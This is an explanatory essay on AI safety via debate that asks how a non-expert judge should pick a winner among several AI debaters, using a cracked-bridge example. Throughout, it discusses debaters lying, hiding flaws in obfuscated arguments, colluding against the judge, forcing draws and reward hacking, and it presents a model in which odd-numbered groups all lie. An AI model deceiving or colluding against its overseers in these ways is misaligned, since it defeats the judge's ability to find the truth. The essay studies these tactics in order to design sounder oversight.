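# How a human judge should pick a winner when more than two AI debaters argue

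## How AI debate works with two parties

AI safety via debate is a method for training and supervising AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check by themselves. Two AI systems, called debaters or parties, argue over a question before a judge who knows less than they do or reasons less well. The judge, who is a person or a model standing in for one, names a winner, and this decision is called the verdict. Training rewards the winner, so over many debates both systems learn to argue in whatever way wins. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method at the AI company OpenAI in *AI safety via debate*, hoping that in a well-designed game the way to win would be to tell the truth. A party that defends the correct answer with true statements is called the honest party.

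### Why have AI systems argue

In much of AI training, a person scores what a system produces, and the system changes to earn higher scores. Irving and colleagues order tasks by how hard they are for a person to supervise. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a photograph. Few people could steer a robot's joints through a backflip, but anyone can see whether it landed. For still harder tasks, a person can neither produce a good answer nor recognise one. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a shorter account for general readers, gives the example of a system that coordinates a large set of industrial robots.

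Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising systems whose work exceeds the supervisor's ability to check it. Scoring such work by how good it looks rewards the wrong behavior. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues) compares this to paying a physicist according to how good the answers look to a layperson, which encourages lazy, wrong answers. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) imagines an AI agent that carries out a whole social-science study. The agent might calculate hundreds of statistics on different subgroups, then write up the most surprising one as though that had been the plan all along. Even an expert would struggle to catch this from the finished paper.

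Debate relies on the hope that judging an argument is easier than judging an answer. OpenAI compares the human judge to jurors who listen to two expert witnesses disagree about a forensic test that the jurors could never run themselves. The second AI system searches a long and technical answer for mistakes, which is the part of the job that is too hard for the person.

### The game

Irving and colleagues define the game in five steps.

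1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides which debater won.
5. The winner gains what the loser loses, and each debater tries to make its own win as likely as possible.

The judge works from an instruction in ordinary language, for instance that the winner is whoever said the most useful true thing.

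"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a debate about where to go on vacation. Alice answers first with Alaska, and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would pick Bob. Alice then points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one debater resigns because they see no further statement that could change the judge's mind. The judge's confidence is not enough to end it, since the judge may have felt sure of Bali before anyone mentioned the passport. Alice also cannot switch to Hawaii, because Bali was a sufficient reply to Alaska and a debater who changes arguments loses.

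The debaters in this game choose their own answers and neither has to lie, so two debaters can settle a question with many possible answers. If Alice opens with anything but the best destination, Bob can name a better one and win, so her only safe opening is the best destination. This assumes that the judge can rank any two destinations correctly and that the debaters play perfectly.

In training, the verdict sets the reward that each debater learns to increase. One model can play both sides, which keeps them equally strong. Human time is expensive, so another model can learn to predict the human's verdicts and judge most of the debates. After training, developers can use the answer from step two and skip the argument. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests debate as a way for a weaker judge to label a stronger model's answers for reward. *Debate Training Reduces Reward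 Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) applies debate training to reward hacking, in which a system collects reward without doing the task as its developers intended.

### The central claim

Irving and colleagues base the method on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They played an informal version in which two people argued over whether a photograph, hidden from the judge, showed a cat or a dog, and the honest player usually won. Suppose the honest player points to the cat's green eye. The liar has to call it a blade of grass, and then has to explain why no green shows above or below it. Each lie must fit every surrounding fact that the opponent might bring up next.

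If the claim holds, training should reach an equilibrium in which both debaters are honest. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no party can gain by changing only its own. If both debaters are telling the truth as convincingly as they can, one who starts to lie becomes easy to refute and wins less often, so neither has a reason to start. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show before basing a safety argument on debate. It formally requires that, at equilibrium, no dishonest answer earn a higher reward.

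Whether lying is harder depends on the question and the judge, and "AI safety via debate" (2018) treats it as a matter for experiment. The paper's own test used images of handwritten digits, with a judge program that could recognise a digit from a few pixels. Two debaters saw the whole image, named the digit each would argue for, and took turns revealing pixels until the judge had six. With six random pixels, the judge identified 59.4% of the images correctly. When an honest debater and a liar chose the pixels, it sided with the honest one on 88.9%. Much of that gain came from making the liar commit to one false digit at the start. When the liar could change its answer during the game, the honest debater won only 74.4% of the time.

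The result is encouraging, but the setting favored honesty because no debater could misreport a pixel. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, note that a compelling lie may beat the correct answer on a question such as which of two immigration policies is better. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found that an AI debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, though many of their verdicts were still wrong.

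### What an ideal debate can decide

The theoretical case for debate comes from computational complexity, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, which means its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Working alone, this judge can answer the class of problems called P. If one AI system gives it a candidate solution, it can also answer the problems in NP, where every "yes" has a proof that is quick to check. For example, finding out whether any setting of a thousand switches satisfies a long list of rules may be very hard, but checking a given setting is easy.

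Direct judging stops at NP. Add a second system that attacks whatever the first one offers, and the test becomes whether Alice has an opening statement that survives every reply Bob could make. Longer debates extend the pattern. For a question $q$, statements $x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots$ and a judge $H$ who answers 1 for "yes", Alice can force a win exactly when

$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots) = 1.$$

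Alice wins under optimal play if she can make a statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she can make a further statement, and so on, until the judge says yes. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal debate can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation runs. Perfect play in Go with a turn limit is one example.

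Counting primes shows how such a weak judge can do this. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below roughly a million and how many of them are in the lower half of that range. Subtraction gives the count for the upper half. If her total is false, the count for at least one half must be false too, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half in the same way, Bob picks again, and after about twenty rounds a single number is left. The judge checks whether it is prime. If Alice is honest, Bob can't find a false count, because her count is true for every half he might pick.

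*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for any problem that debate can decide efficiently, the amount the judge must inspect grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. One debater writes out every step of a computation, the other points to a step that is wrong, and the judge inspects only that step.

All of this assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues offer the theorem as an analogy and do not expect real systems to reach all of PSPACE. The error-free judge is the more troubling assumption when the judge is human, and it is made worse by how little the judge checks. In the prime-counting debate, the verdict depends on one final check, and a judge who gets it wrong gives the win to the liar. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak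 and colleagues (2026) studied debaters who must learn the right answers from verdicts. They constructed problems on which the best learner makes at most $d$ mistakes under a perfect judge, but $k$ corrupted verdicts force every learner to make a number of mistakes proportional to $d \times k$. They add that training may never find a winning strategy for the honest side, even if one exists.

### Why one flaw is enough

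Irving and colleagues base the judge's task on the fact that a conclusion fails if any step it depends on fails. A debater therefore wins by exposing a flaw in one of the opponent's arguments, even if the opponent gave several. Competitive debating among people instead penalises a speaker who leaves any argument unanswered. The one-flaw rule keeps an AI debate short. The full case for an answer branches into far more points and counterpoints than a person could read, but if the answer is false, at least one branch contains a flaw, and the honest debater can take the judge directly to it. Some judges may find the rule unnatural, particularly when a debater who loses on a minor point made a moving one elsewhere.

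*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how a debate about software might go. One AI system writes a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a certain function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The first system traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes one step, a call to an outside library. The first system cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer answers that the live system runs a different version of the library. The judge then only has to look up which version the live system runs.

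Some arguments can survive an error in one of their parts. Li and colleagues consider a claim that holds if a majority of the published papers on a subject are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers. If Alice says that 66 support the claim and Bob discredits one, 65 remain and the claim still holds. If she says that exactly 50 do, one bad paper is enough to defeat it, but Bob may have to check all 50 to find it. Their protocol therefore lets Bob either win by showing that Alice's majority is too narrow or pick one paper she has vouched for and continue the debate on that paper alone. He can pick at random, because if Alice claims 66 when fewer than half of the 99 are sound, she must have vouched falsely for at least a quarter of the 66, and over repeated debates Bob will soon pick one of those.

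Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, ran debates between people on physics problems and found that a dishonest debater could often hide a fatal error among so many plausible steps that neither side knew where it was. They illustrate this with a huge number whose prime factors nobody can feasibly compute. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors, because none lie below some value X and none lie above it. One of those two statements is false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which would be able to factor the number. The newer protocols of Brown-Cohen and of Li limit the damage from such obfuscated arguments, but they accept only cases that do not depend on small errors in single steps.

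### Why one side's gain must be the other's loss

Debaters can be expected to point out flaws to the judge only if they have a reason to. Debate gives them one by making the reward zero-sum, so one party gains only what the other loses. If a verdict is worth $V$ to Alice, it is worth $-V$ to Bob.

Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters whenever both have been honest, but thought this would make matters worse because the judge has no prior definition of honesty to apply. Two debaters who get more reward by agreeing could settle on statements that are consistent with each other but all false. Zero-sum reward removes the incentive to keep such an agreement, since either debater does better by exposing the other.

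Making debate a two-player zero-sum game also simplifies the theory. A given player gets the same expected reward at every equilibrium of such a game, a standard result that Kovařík and Carey use in their analysis. Neither debater's expected reward therefore depends on which equilibrium training reaches. The result doesn't guarantee honesty, because if a lie persuades the judge, the judge will reward it at equilibrium too.

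### Four debaters and a cracked bridge

A road bridge has a crack in one of its main girders. The engineers have narrowed the cause to a faulty weld, a seized bearing, a sinking pier, or lorries heavier than the designers allowed for, and they ask which is right. Four AI debaters take part. Party A argues for the weld, B for the bearing, C for the pier and D for the lorries. The bearing is the actual cause, so B is the honest party. The judge is the official who must approve the repair, and is not an engineer.

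Suppose at first that only A and B are arguing. B says that a crack from a faulty weld would start at the weld, and produces a photograph in which the crack plainly starts somewhere else. The official can see this in the photograph and rejects A's explanation. That single judgment makes B the winner, identifies the bearing as the cause to repair, and determines both parties' rewards.

With C and D back in the debate, the photograph still rules out the weld, but it gives the official no reason to prefer the bearing to the pier or the lorries. B found the flaw, but C and D benefit from it just as much. Each party is also committed to one cause, so they can't search through all the alternatives as the two debaters could with vacation destinations. Irving and colleagues sketched variants with more agents, but the game at the centre of their theory has two. A yes-or-no verdict is enough to pick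 a winner between two debaters, but rejecting one of four still leaves the official with three explanations to choose from.

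## What the judge is asked to decide

When only A and B argued about the bridge, the official's verdict named a winner, selected an answer, assigned the reward and marked the loser's case as refuted. One decision could do all four because exactly one of the two answers was right and exactly one debater defended each answer. Neither condition has to hold once a third debater joins. The official then needs to know which of the four the verdict is meant to do, because a decision that does one well may do another badly.

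### How the four jobs come apart

Barnes and colleagues told the judges in their two-party debates to assume that at least one debater never lies or misleads. Under that assumption, if the judge catches one debater in a lie, the other must be honest, which settles the debate. The judge can also accept any point on which the two agree. With four parties, catching A in a lie still leaves three who might be honest, so the official would have to catch three liars to be sure the fourth was honest. C and D may both be lying when they agree, so the official can safely accept only the points on which all four agree.

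Debaters whose own answers are wrong can also refute others. Suppose D, who blames the lorries, shows with survey measurements that the pier has not moved, and C, who blames the pier, rules out the lorries with weighbridge records. Together with B's photograph of the weld, this leaves only the bearing. B has the right answer but refuted just one of its three rivals. If the reward goes to the right answer, C and D earn nothing for evidence the official needed, and a debater whose own answer has already been refuted has no reason to produce any. If the reward goes to refutations, B, C and D tie with one each, and the verdict no longer identifies the bearing as the cause.

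If a fifth debater, E, also argues for the bearing, the judge can still easily choose an answer, but choosing the bearing no longer identifies a single winner. Someone must also decide how B and E should share the reward.

All the answers may also be wrong. Perhaps the crack began at a badly drilled bolt hole that no party has mentioned. An official who must name one of the four causes will then approve a useless repair, however well the parties argue. Training can't correct this while each party is committed to one cause.

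Current experiments exclude these cases by design. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), two models argue over a detective story, one accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Carro and colleagues assigned their debaters two opposing statements and forbade them to concede. In both experiments, a judge who rejects one side has found the answer. This makes accuracy easy to measure, but it gives no evidence about judges who face several wrong answers or two debaters with the same right answer.

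Most research on larger groups of AI agents doesn't involve a judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* distinguishes debate before a judge from the methods usually called "multi-agent debate", in which several models discuss a problem and then decide by majority vote.

### Judging the answer or the party

The official could ignore how well each party performed and say only what cracked the girder. This is the decision the engineers need. It treats B and E as one position and lets the official combine evidence from anyone, including parties whose own answers have failed. But it doesn't settle how to reward the parties, and training depends on that.

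Judging the parties does settle who wins. Irving and colleagues suggest telling the judge to choose whoever said the most useful true thing, which means judging each party's contribution. They would also let the judge punish a debater whom the opponent exposes as misleading, even if the debate then fails to answer the original question. In the bridge example, D might win under their instruction for the survey measurements, although the lorries did no harm. The official could then no longer infer the cause from who won and would need to give a separate verdict on the answer. If only the verdict on the parties were rewarded, training would improve whatever won that verdict, and the chosen answer would improve only to the extent that the same qualities also made it better.

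A judge choosing between parties also has to know how much of each case to weigh. Under the one-flaw rule, a single exposed error can decide a debate between two parties. In a progress update on its debate research, Anthropic (2023) described a design in which the judge considers the entire argument on a two-choice question instead of a single decisive point. The company expected this design to be less brittle, but to make some questions extremely resource-intensive to resolve and others perhaps impossible. Four parties would make both approaches harder, because the judge would have four full cases to weigh and a decisive point between A and B might have no bearing on C or D.

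### A new pair of agents at each step

The official could also judge the debate statement by statement. Irving and colleagues sketch a version of this in which different agents speak at each step. At step $n$, a fresh pair, Alice$_n$ and Bob$_n$, make the statements $a_n$ and $b_n$. The judge sees the whole series of pairs,

$$(a_0,b_0),\,(a_1,b_1),\,\ldots,\,(a_{n-1},b_{n-1}),$$

and decides who won each one. One member of a pair gains what the other loses, so the game stays zero-sum however many pairs take part.

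This gives an agent less reason to defend earlier mistakes. Suppose Alice$_2$ says that workers greased the bearing last spring, and by step 7 the maintenance log has shown that they did not. If a single Alice had spoken throughout, she would be tempted to explain the log away, since her reward would depend on the whole debate. Alice$_7$ is rewarded only for her own exchange with Bob$_7$, so she loses no reward by admitting that the claim was false, whether Alice$_2$ lied or made a mistake. She can then use her turn to say something true.

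To pick a winner for each pair of debaters, the judge must decide whether statements in the middle of the debate were good or bad, which is difficult. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go. An amateur can easily tell who won a game between two professionals by counting the final score, and can reasonably guess that the winner is the stronger player, but will struggle to say which moves were mistakes, even when looking back on the complete game. A single verdict on the whole debate is easier because the judge can wait until the argument reaches something simple enough to check.

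People who trace AI agents' failures have a similar problem. For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), three annotators read the logs of failed tasks and marked the agent and the step responsible. Often several agents had made mistakes, and the annotators had to decide which one had caused the failure. Each annotator spent 23 to 31 hours on the work, and they were uncertain about 15% to 30% of their labels.

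Choosing the step is a stricter task than choosing the agent. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) scores the two separately because an agent can speak many times, so a guess may name the right agent but the wrong step. The annotators for *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) all had at least a year's experience with LLM-based agentic systems. Their agreement was 0.72 when naming the agent and 0.64 when naming the step, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

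That gap is small, and the records came from failed tasks, where no opponent pointed out errors as one would in a debate. But the annotators only had to find one decisive mistake per record, and the agents had no reason to hide it. A judge of Alice and Bob would have to rule on every pair, and Alice and Bob would earn their rewards by persuading the judge.

Irving and colleagues think the many-agent version may be the stronger model if people can overcome the difficulties of judging and training it. It can simulate any two-party debate by giving every Alice the same score and every Bob the opposite score, so that all the Alices have the same aim as a single Alice would. They know of no natural way to simulate the general many-agent game with two players. A single Alice who speaks at every step would again have her own earlier statements to defend.

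The design adds agents but doesn't give the judge more answers to compare. Each verdict still concerns one Alice and one Bob, so the judge has no direct way to choose among the weld, the bearing, the pier and the lorries.

### Whether the judge may say "none"

If all four causes may be wrong, the official could be allowed to reject them all, but it is hard to decide what the parties should then receive. Suppose a winner normally gets one unit of reward and the others get nothing, while a verdict of "none" gives each party a quarter of a unit, which keeps the total the same. Any party with less than a one-in-four chance of winning would then prefer "none" and could pursue it by confusing the official. Barnes and colleagues list a similar tactic as a possible weakness of their two-party debates, where a dishonest debater who can't win may try to force a draw.

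The designers could instead give every party nothing if the official answers "none". The game would then no longer be zero-sum, because all four would gain if the official believed that one of them must be right, so no party would have a reason to mention the bolt hole.

For questions too hard for the debate to settle, Irving and colleagues propose that the judge reward a party who admits ignorance and successfully argues that the ignorance is justified. In their vacation example, Alice could argue that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare. Bob would then have to name an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska offsets. Without the requirement to argue, a party could win every debate by saying that nobody can know. In the bridge debate, a party might argue that the inspection was too limited to identify the cause, and the others could try to show that the existing evidence is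 enough. The designers would notice if parties pleaded ignorance so often that the debates became useless, but they might not notice if a party won with a confident answer when it should have admitted ignorance.

AI models that are allowed to answer "none of the above" sometimes choose it when another option is right, and sometimes miss it when it is the correct answer. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) reports tests of models that answer questions about images. When the researchers added "none of the above" to four options that already included the right answer, one model's accuracy on the CUB dataset fell from 61.4% to 55.7%. When they removed the right answer, making "none of the above" correct, models often still picked one of the other options. Human judges may behave differently, especially after hearing a debate.

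Putting a price on mistakes gives a judge a clearer rule. The prompts in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) offer a model 4 points for a right answer and 0 for abstaining, and take away 0.5, 1 or 2 points for a wrong one. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, choosing it under the heaviest penalty is worth more than abstaining when

$$4p-2(1-p)>0,\quad\text{or}\quad p>\tfrac13.$$

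Under the lightest penalty, the threshold falls to one in nine. Suppose the official rules out the weld and thinks the other three causes are equally likely and the only ones possible. At a penalty of 2, guessing and abstaining are worth the same, and at a penalty of 1 the official should guess. For a real bridge, the official would compare the cost of a mistaken repair with that of another inspection. The official also needs to distinguish "all these causes are wrong" from "the debate has not shown which is right", because the engineers would respond differently to the two.

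### Why a third player makes the game harder to solve

Irving and colleagues also warn that the theory becomes more complicated with more than two players. A computer can find an equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game in polynomial time (the class P). For games with more players, written out as a table of every choice and payoff, the problem belongs to a larger class called PPAD, whose problems always have a solution that is quick to check, but no known method is guaranteed to find one quickly.

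*A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* (Goldberg, 2011) introduces problems of this type with a maze that has a single entrance. The maze must contain a dead end or a fork, because a path with neither would lead out through a second opening. You can find one in a small maze by walking, but in an exponentially large maze the search may take far too long, even though you know one is there and would recognise it. PPAD lies between P and NP, and Goldberg grants that the evidence for its hardness is weaker than the evidence for the hardest problems in NP.

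A third player can create this difficulty without doing anything. Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, point out that adding a passive player turns a two-player game that is not zero-sum into a three-player game that is. In Goldberg's example, the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag worth 8 to each if both go after it, and either can catch a hare alone, worth 1. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. Adding a landowner who makes no choices and loses whatever the hunters gain makes the game zero-sum.

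| What the hunters choose | First hunter | Second hunter | Landowner | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Both stag | 8 | 8 | −16 | 0 |
| First stag, second hare | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| First hare, second stag | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Both hare | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0 |

Every row adds up to zero, but the hunters face the same decision as before, so the equilibria have not changed. A fast method for all three-player zero-sum games would therefore also solve every two-player game, including those in which the players' interests partly coincide. Computer scientists have shown that finding an equilibrium in two-player games is as hard as any problem in PPAD.

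The hunters also gain together at the landowner's expense. When there are only two debaters, they can't both gain by agreeing on a lie, but when there are four, two of them can.

An equilibrium strategy also protects a player less when there are more than two players. In a two-player zero-sum game without a built-in advantage, an equilibrium strategy does not lose on average, whatever the opponent does. Brown and Sandholm contrast this with a game in which several lemonade sellers each pick a spot on a ring and want to be as far from the others as possible. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If each seller chooses a spot based on a different equilibrium, they will probably not end up evenly spaced. So finding one truthful equilibrium for a debate among several parties does not show that separately trained parties will reach it.

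The same problem arises when teams of Alices and Bobs simulate a two-party debate. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) proves that when two independent players face another two, finding even an approximate equilibrium is as hard as any problem in PPAD, although teammates receive the same payoff. A shared score gives the Alices a common aim but does not ensure that they can coordinate. Training one model to speak for every Alice would avoid much of this problem, because the model could plan for the whole team.

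These results describe the worst cases, and some games with many players are much easier. *The Complexity of Two-Team Polymatrix Games with Independent Adversaries* (2024) describes one such class, in which players in a network play a zero-sum game with each neighbor. *A Survey of Decision Making in Adversarial Games* (2022) reports that computers can solve these games in polynomial time and that a standard family of learning methods converges to their equilibria. Each player's payoff must be the sum of its results against its neighbors, so the class excludes a contest that splits four parties into pairs but rewards only the overall champion.

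Training can also succeed without a proof that it will reach equilibrium. Brown and Sandholm's program Pluribus had no such proof for six-player poker, but it learned the game by playing against copies of itself and beat elite professionals. It had a reliable training signal because the rules of poker determine who wins each hand, while AI debaters depend on the judge to decide who wins.

### Whether the debate needs more than two parties

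The theory gives a good reason to use only two debaters. If B may name any cause, B can answer A's weld with the bearing, the pier, the lorries or the bolt hole. If B always finds the best alternative, no further opponents are needed, as in the vacation debate. Two debaters who can choose freely may even cover more answers than four who can't, since none of the four could argue for the bolt hole. This holds only if B can find the best alternative and the official can correctly compare any two causes.

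More parties make sense if B is likely to miss something. If one model plays both sides, both have the same gaps in knowledge, and a system with different training might notice the bolt hole. More parties also make sense if the answers already have their own defenders, for example if four companies have each submitted a system's diagnosis and want it heard. But adding a party has risks. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) gives a model with two possible answers in which one extra party can move every party from the true answer to the false one.

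Cross-examination offers the clearest theoretical gain from extra agents. Barnes and colleagues found that dishonest debaters escaped refutation by switching between meanings of a phrase. In a debate about a melting iceberg with an air bubble inside, "the iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice and the air together, whichever suited the point under attack. Their remedy lets a debater question a copy of the opponent as it was when it made the disputed statement. The copy has no access to the later debate, so it can't choose whichever meaning will turn out to be convenient. If its answer contradicts the opponent's current position, the debater can show the judge both. For human debaters, who can't be copied, they suggested teams of two, with one member of each team kept out of the room until needed.

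In the idealised theory, this extends what debate can decide from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose "yes" answers may need exponentially long proofs. Barnes and colleagues also suspect that the game has no equilibrium. They compare it to two teams playing rock-paper-scissors, where teammates must make the same move without communicating in secret and all the players are copies of one another. Any method teammates could use to predict each other would also let their opponents predict them.

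In cross-examination, the copies answer questions, but the judge still chooses between two sides. This design therefore supports using more agents to test an answer, but gives much less support to showing the judge more answers at once.

### Three tests for a judge's instructions

The AI alignment researcher Abram Demski proposed conditions for any judging rule, whatever the number of debaters. If the judge follows the rule, telling the truth must be the equilibrium for the questions at hand. The rule must also give the debaters a useful signal when they are not at equilibrium, or training may never reach it. Finally, a real person, perhaps with some coaching, must be able to follow the rule, both early in training when the debaters argue badly and later when they argue well.

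The simplest instruction, to back whichever answer seems most likely, can fail the first two of these tests. Demski considers a judge who can add only two numbers at a time and has to learn the total of a long list. The debaters should state subtotals and repeatedly halve the part in dispute, as with the count of primes. Early in training, the judge has no reason to trust their subtotals, so a debater gains nothing by stating them and gives the opponent more to attack. Later, a judge who has learned that the first debater is usually right may accept its total and pay little attention to the objection, in which case the debate no longer enforces honesty. The opposite rule, which treats any unanswered statement as true, favors whoever speaks last.

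Another rule for the bridge is to dismiss any party caught in a lie and choose the last one left. The official could follow this rule easily, but early in training all four parties will probably say false things, so the winner may just be the one whose lies are hardest to spot. Barnes and colleagues had a similar concern that in two-party debate, a judge who rewards only complete honesty may give debaters no reason to become slightly more honest.

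Judging each exchange separately gives more feedback, since D could get credit for the survey measurements while wrongly blaming the lorries. The feedback would depend on how the official weighed a better argument against a newly exposed flaw. Irving and colleagues expect this choice to have a large effect on debaters who are near equilibrium but not at it. The official would also have to make it dozens of times, about engineering claims from the middle of a dispute.

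## Choosing among all parties in one verdict

The simplest way to judge the bridge debate is to hear all four parties and give one verdict at the end. The official can name either the party that argued best or the cause that now seems most probable. This takes a single hearing and lets the official draw on evidence from all four. But the result can depend on things unrelated to the girder, such as how many parties took part and who spoke first.

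### Why an odd number of parties might lie

Sornwanee shows how much can depend on the number of parties alone. In this model the question has two possible answers, say the bearing (true) and the weld (false), and every party knows which is true. The parties take turns committing to either answer, and each hears the earlier choices before making its own. If they all agree, the judge must accept their answer without a debate. If they disagree, they argue for $T$ rounds, and in each round every party adds one piece of evidence for its own answer.

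The judge adds up the evidence without asking who selected it or why, a weakness that Sornwanee calls selection neglect. Each piece adds 1 to the score of the false answer or $1+\lambda$ to the score of the true one, so $\lambda$ measures how much easier the truth is to support. If $a$ parties name the true answer and $b$ name the false one, the final scores are

$$S_{\text{true}}=\ln \pi_{\text{true}}+aT(1+\lambda),\qquad S_{\text{false}}=\ln \pi_{\text{false}}+bT,$$

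where $\pi$ is the probability that the judge gave each answer at the start. The judge picks the answer with the higher score. If several parties named it, a lottery chooses one of them to receive a reward of 1. Every party also gets a small amount $\varepsilon$ if the judge is right, and a negative $\varepsilon$ means that the parties slightly prefer the judge to be wrong.

The theorems cover $n$ parties under three conditions:

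$$|\lambda|<\frac1n,\qquad |\varepsilon|<\frac1{n^2},\qquad T>\frac{|\ln \pi_{\text{true}}-\ln \pi_{\text{false}}|}{|\lambda|}.$$

The first condition makes one extra advocate worth more than the truth's advantage. The second makes a party care more about winning than about whether the judge is right. The third makes the debate long enough to outweigh the judge's opening opinion. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.1, the debate lasts ten rounds and the judge starts undecided. Each party then adds 11 points if it argues for the bearing and 10 if it argues for the weld. The bearing wins 22 to 20 with two parties on each side, but loses 20 to 11 when one party argues for it and two argue for the weld.

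Sornwanee's first theorem covers the case where the truth is slightly easier to support ($\lambda>0$) and the parties slightly prefer the judge to be wrong ($\varepsilon<0$). At equilibrium, all parties tell the truth if their number is even and lie if it is odd. The second theorem reverses both signs, which reverses the result. Sornwanee assumes that each party makes its best move at every point the game could reach, so working backwards from the last party gives the equilibrium. The table shows these steps for the first theorem with $\varepsilon=-0.01$.

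| Parties | What the earlier parties named | Last party's reward for the truth | Last party's reward for a lie | Better choice |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---|
| 2 | True | 0.49 | −0.01 | Truth |
| 2 | False | 0.99 | 0.50 | Truth |
| 3 | Both true | 0.32 | −0.01 | Truth |
| 3 | One of each | 0.49 | 0.50 | Lie |
| 3 | Both false | 0.00 | 0.33 | Lie |
| 4 | Three true | 0.24 | −0.01 | Truth |
| 4 | Two true, one false | 0.32 | −0.01 | Truth |
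| 4 | One true, two false | 0.49 | 0.33 | Truth |
| 4 | Three false | 0.00 | 0.25 | Lie |

With two parties, the second tells the truth whatever the first did. The first would therefore lose by lying, so both tell the truth.

With three parties, the last one decides the outcome whenever the first two disagree. It would share the reward with one other party either way, so it lies because it slightly prefers a mistaken judge. The second party can predict this. If the first party told the truth, the second can lie knowing the third will join it, which gives it a reward of 0.50 instead of 0.32. If the first party lied, the second would lose by telling the truth. The second party therefore always lies. The first would be in the minority if it told the truth, so it lies too, and all three name the weld.

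A fourth party makes a tie possible, and the truth wins ties. If only one of the first three told the truth, the fourth can join it and share the reward with one party instead of two. Because the fourth will join it, a third party that tells the truth after two lies earns a reward of 0.49, compared with 0.25 for a third lie. Any party that lies earlier loses, so all four name the bearing.

The parties can tie only if there is an even number of them. The outcome therefore depends on which answer is easier to support when the number is even, and on whether the parties want the judge to be right when it is odd. The first two rows below come from Sornwanee's theorems, and the other two follow from the same reasoning.

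| Easier answer to support | What the parties prefer | Even number | Odd number, three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Judge wrong | All truthful | All lie |
| False | Judge right | All lie | All truthful |
| True | Judge right | All truthful | All truthful |
| False | Judge wrong | All lie | All lie |

A developer who doesn't know which row applies can't choose a safe number of parties. The official wouldn't get any warning either, because the parties agree in every case. Three liars would all name the weld, leaving the official with no argument to examine.

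### What the result depends on

Since each party hears the earlier answers, a judge could instead have them all commit to their answers secretly and at the same time. For two parties in the first theorem's case, truth remains the only equilibrium. For three or four, everyone telling the truth is an equilibrium because a lone liar would lose to the majority, but everyone lying is also an equilibrium because a lone truth-teller would lose. Secret commitments therefore don't guarantee honesty among three parties, and among four they allow a dishonest equilibrium that taking turns had ruled out.

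The judge's habit of counting advocates matters more. In this model, three parties who support the weld give it three times as much evidence as one would, even if they all make the same point. If the judge instead weighed the case for each answer once, however many parties made it, honesty would depend on whether the truth is easier to support than the lie, as in two-party debate. If the truth were easier to support, it would win whenever any party named it. A lone truth-teller would collect the whole reward, so no party would gain by lying, whether the number of parties was odd or even. If the lie were easier to support, every party would lie.

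Splitting the reward helps the truth when the number of parties is even. Without splitting, two parties would each get a full unit for naming the winning answer. If the first lies, the second gets 1 for repeating the lie and 0.99 for correcting it, so it repeats the lie. The first party then expects 1 for lying and 0.99 for telling the truth, so both lie. Giving every winner a full reward also means the game is no longer close to zero-sum.

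These results are mathematical and don't include an experiment. They also cover only two possible answers, so they don't show what four parties would do if each could choose among the weld, the bearing, the pier and the lorries. In practice, the official shouldn't treat a second advocate for an answer as new evidence unless that advocate brings some.

### How the other options change a choice

In the model, the judge's comparison of two answers doesn't change when someone adds a third, a property choice theorists call independence of irrelevant alternatives. If the official thinks the bearing is twice as likely as the weld, hearing about the pier may lower both probabilities, but their ratio should stay the same unless the new party also brings evidence about the bearing or the weld.

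People often break this rule. In the similarity effect, for example, a new option takes support mainly from options like it. Suppose an official would back the bearing over the weld 60% of the time, and then a second party argues for the bearing in slightly different words. If the two bearing parties split that 60% equally, each gets 30% and the weld keeps 40%. An official asked to name the most convincing party will then most often name the one defending the weld, even though the bearing still has 60% of the support. Later arguments about duplicate parties and voting rules start from the same problem.

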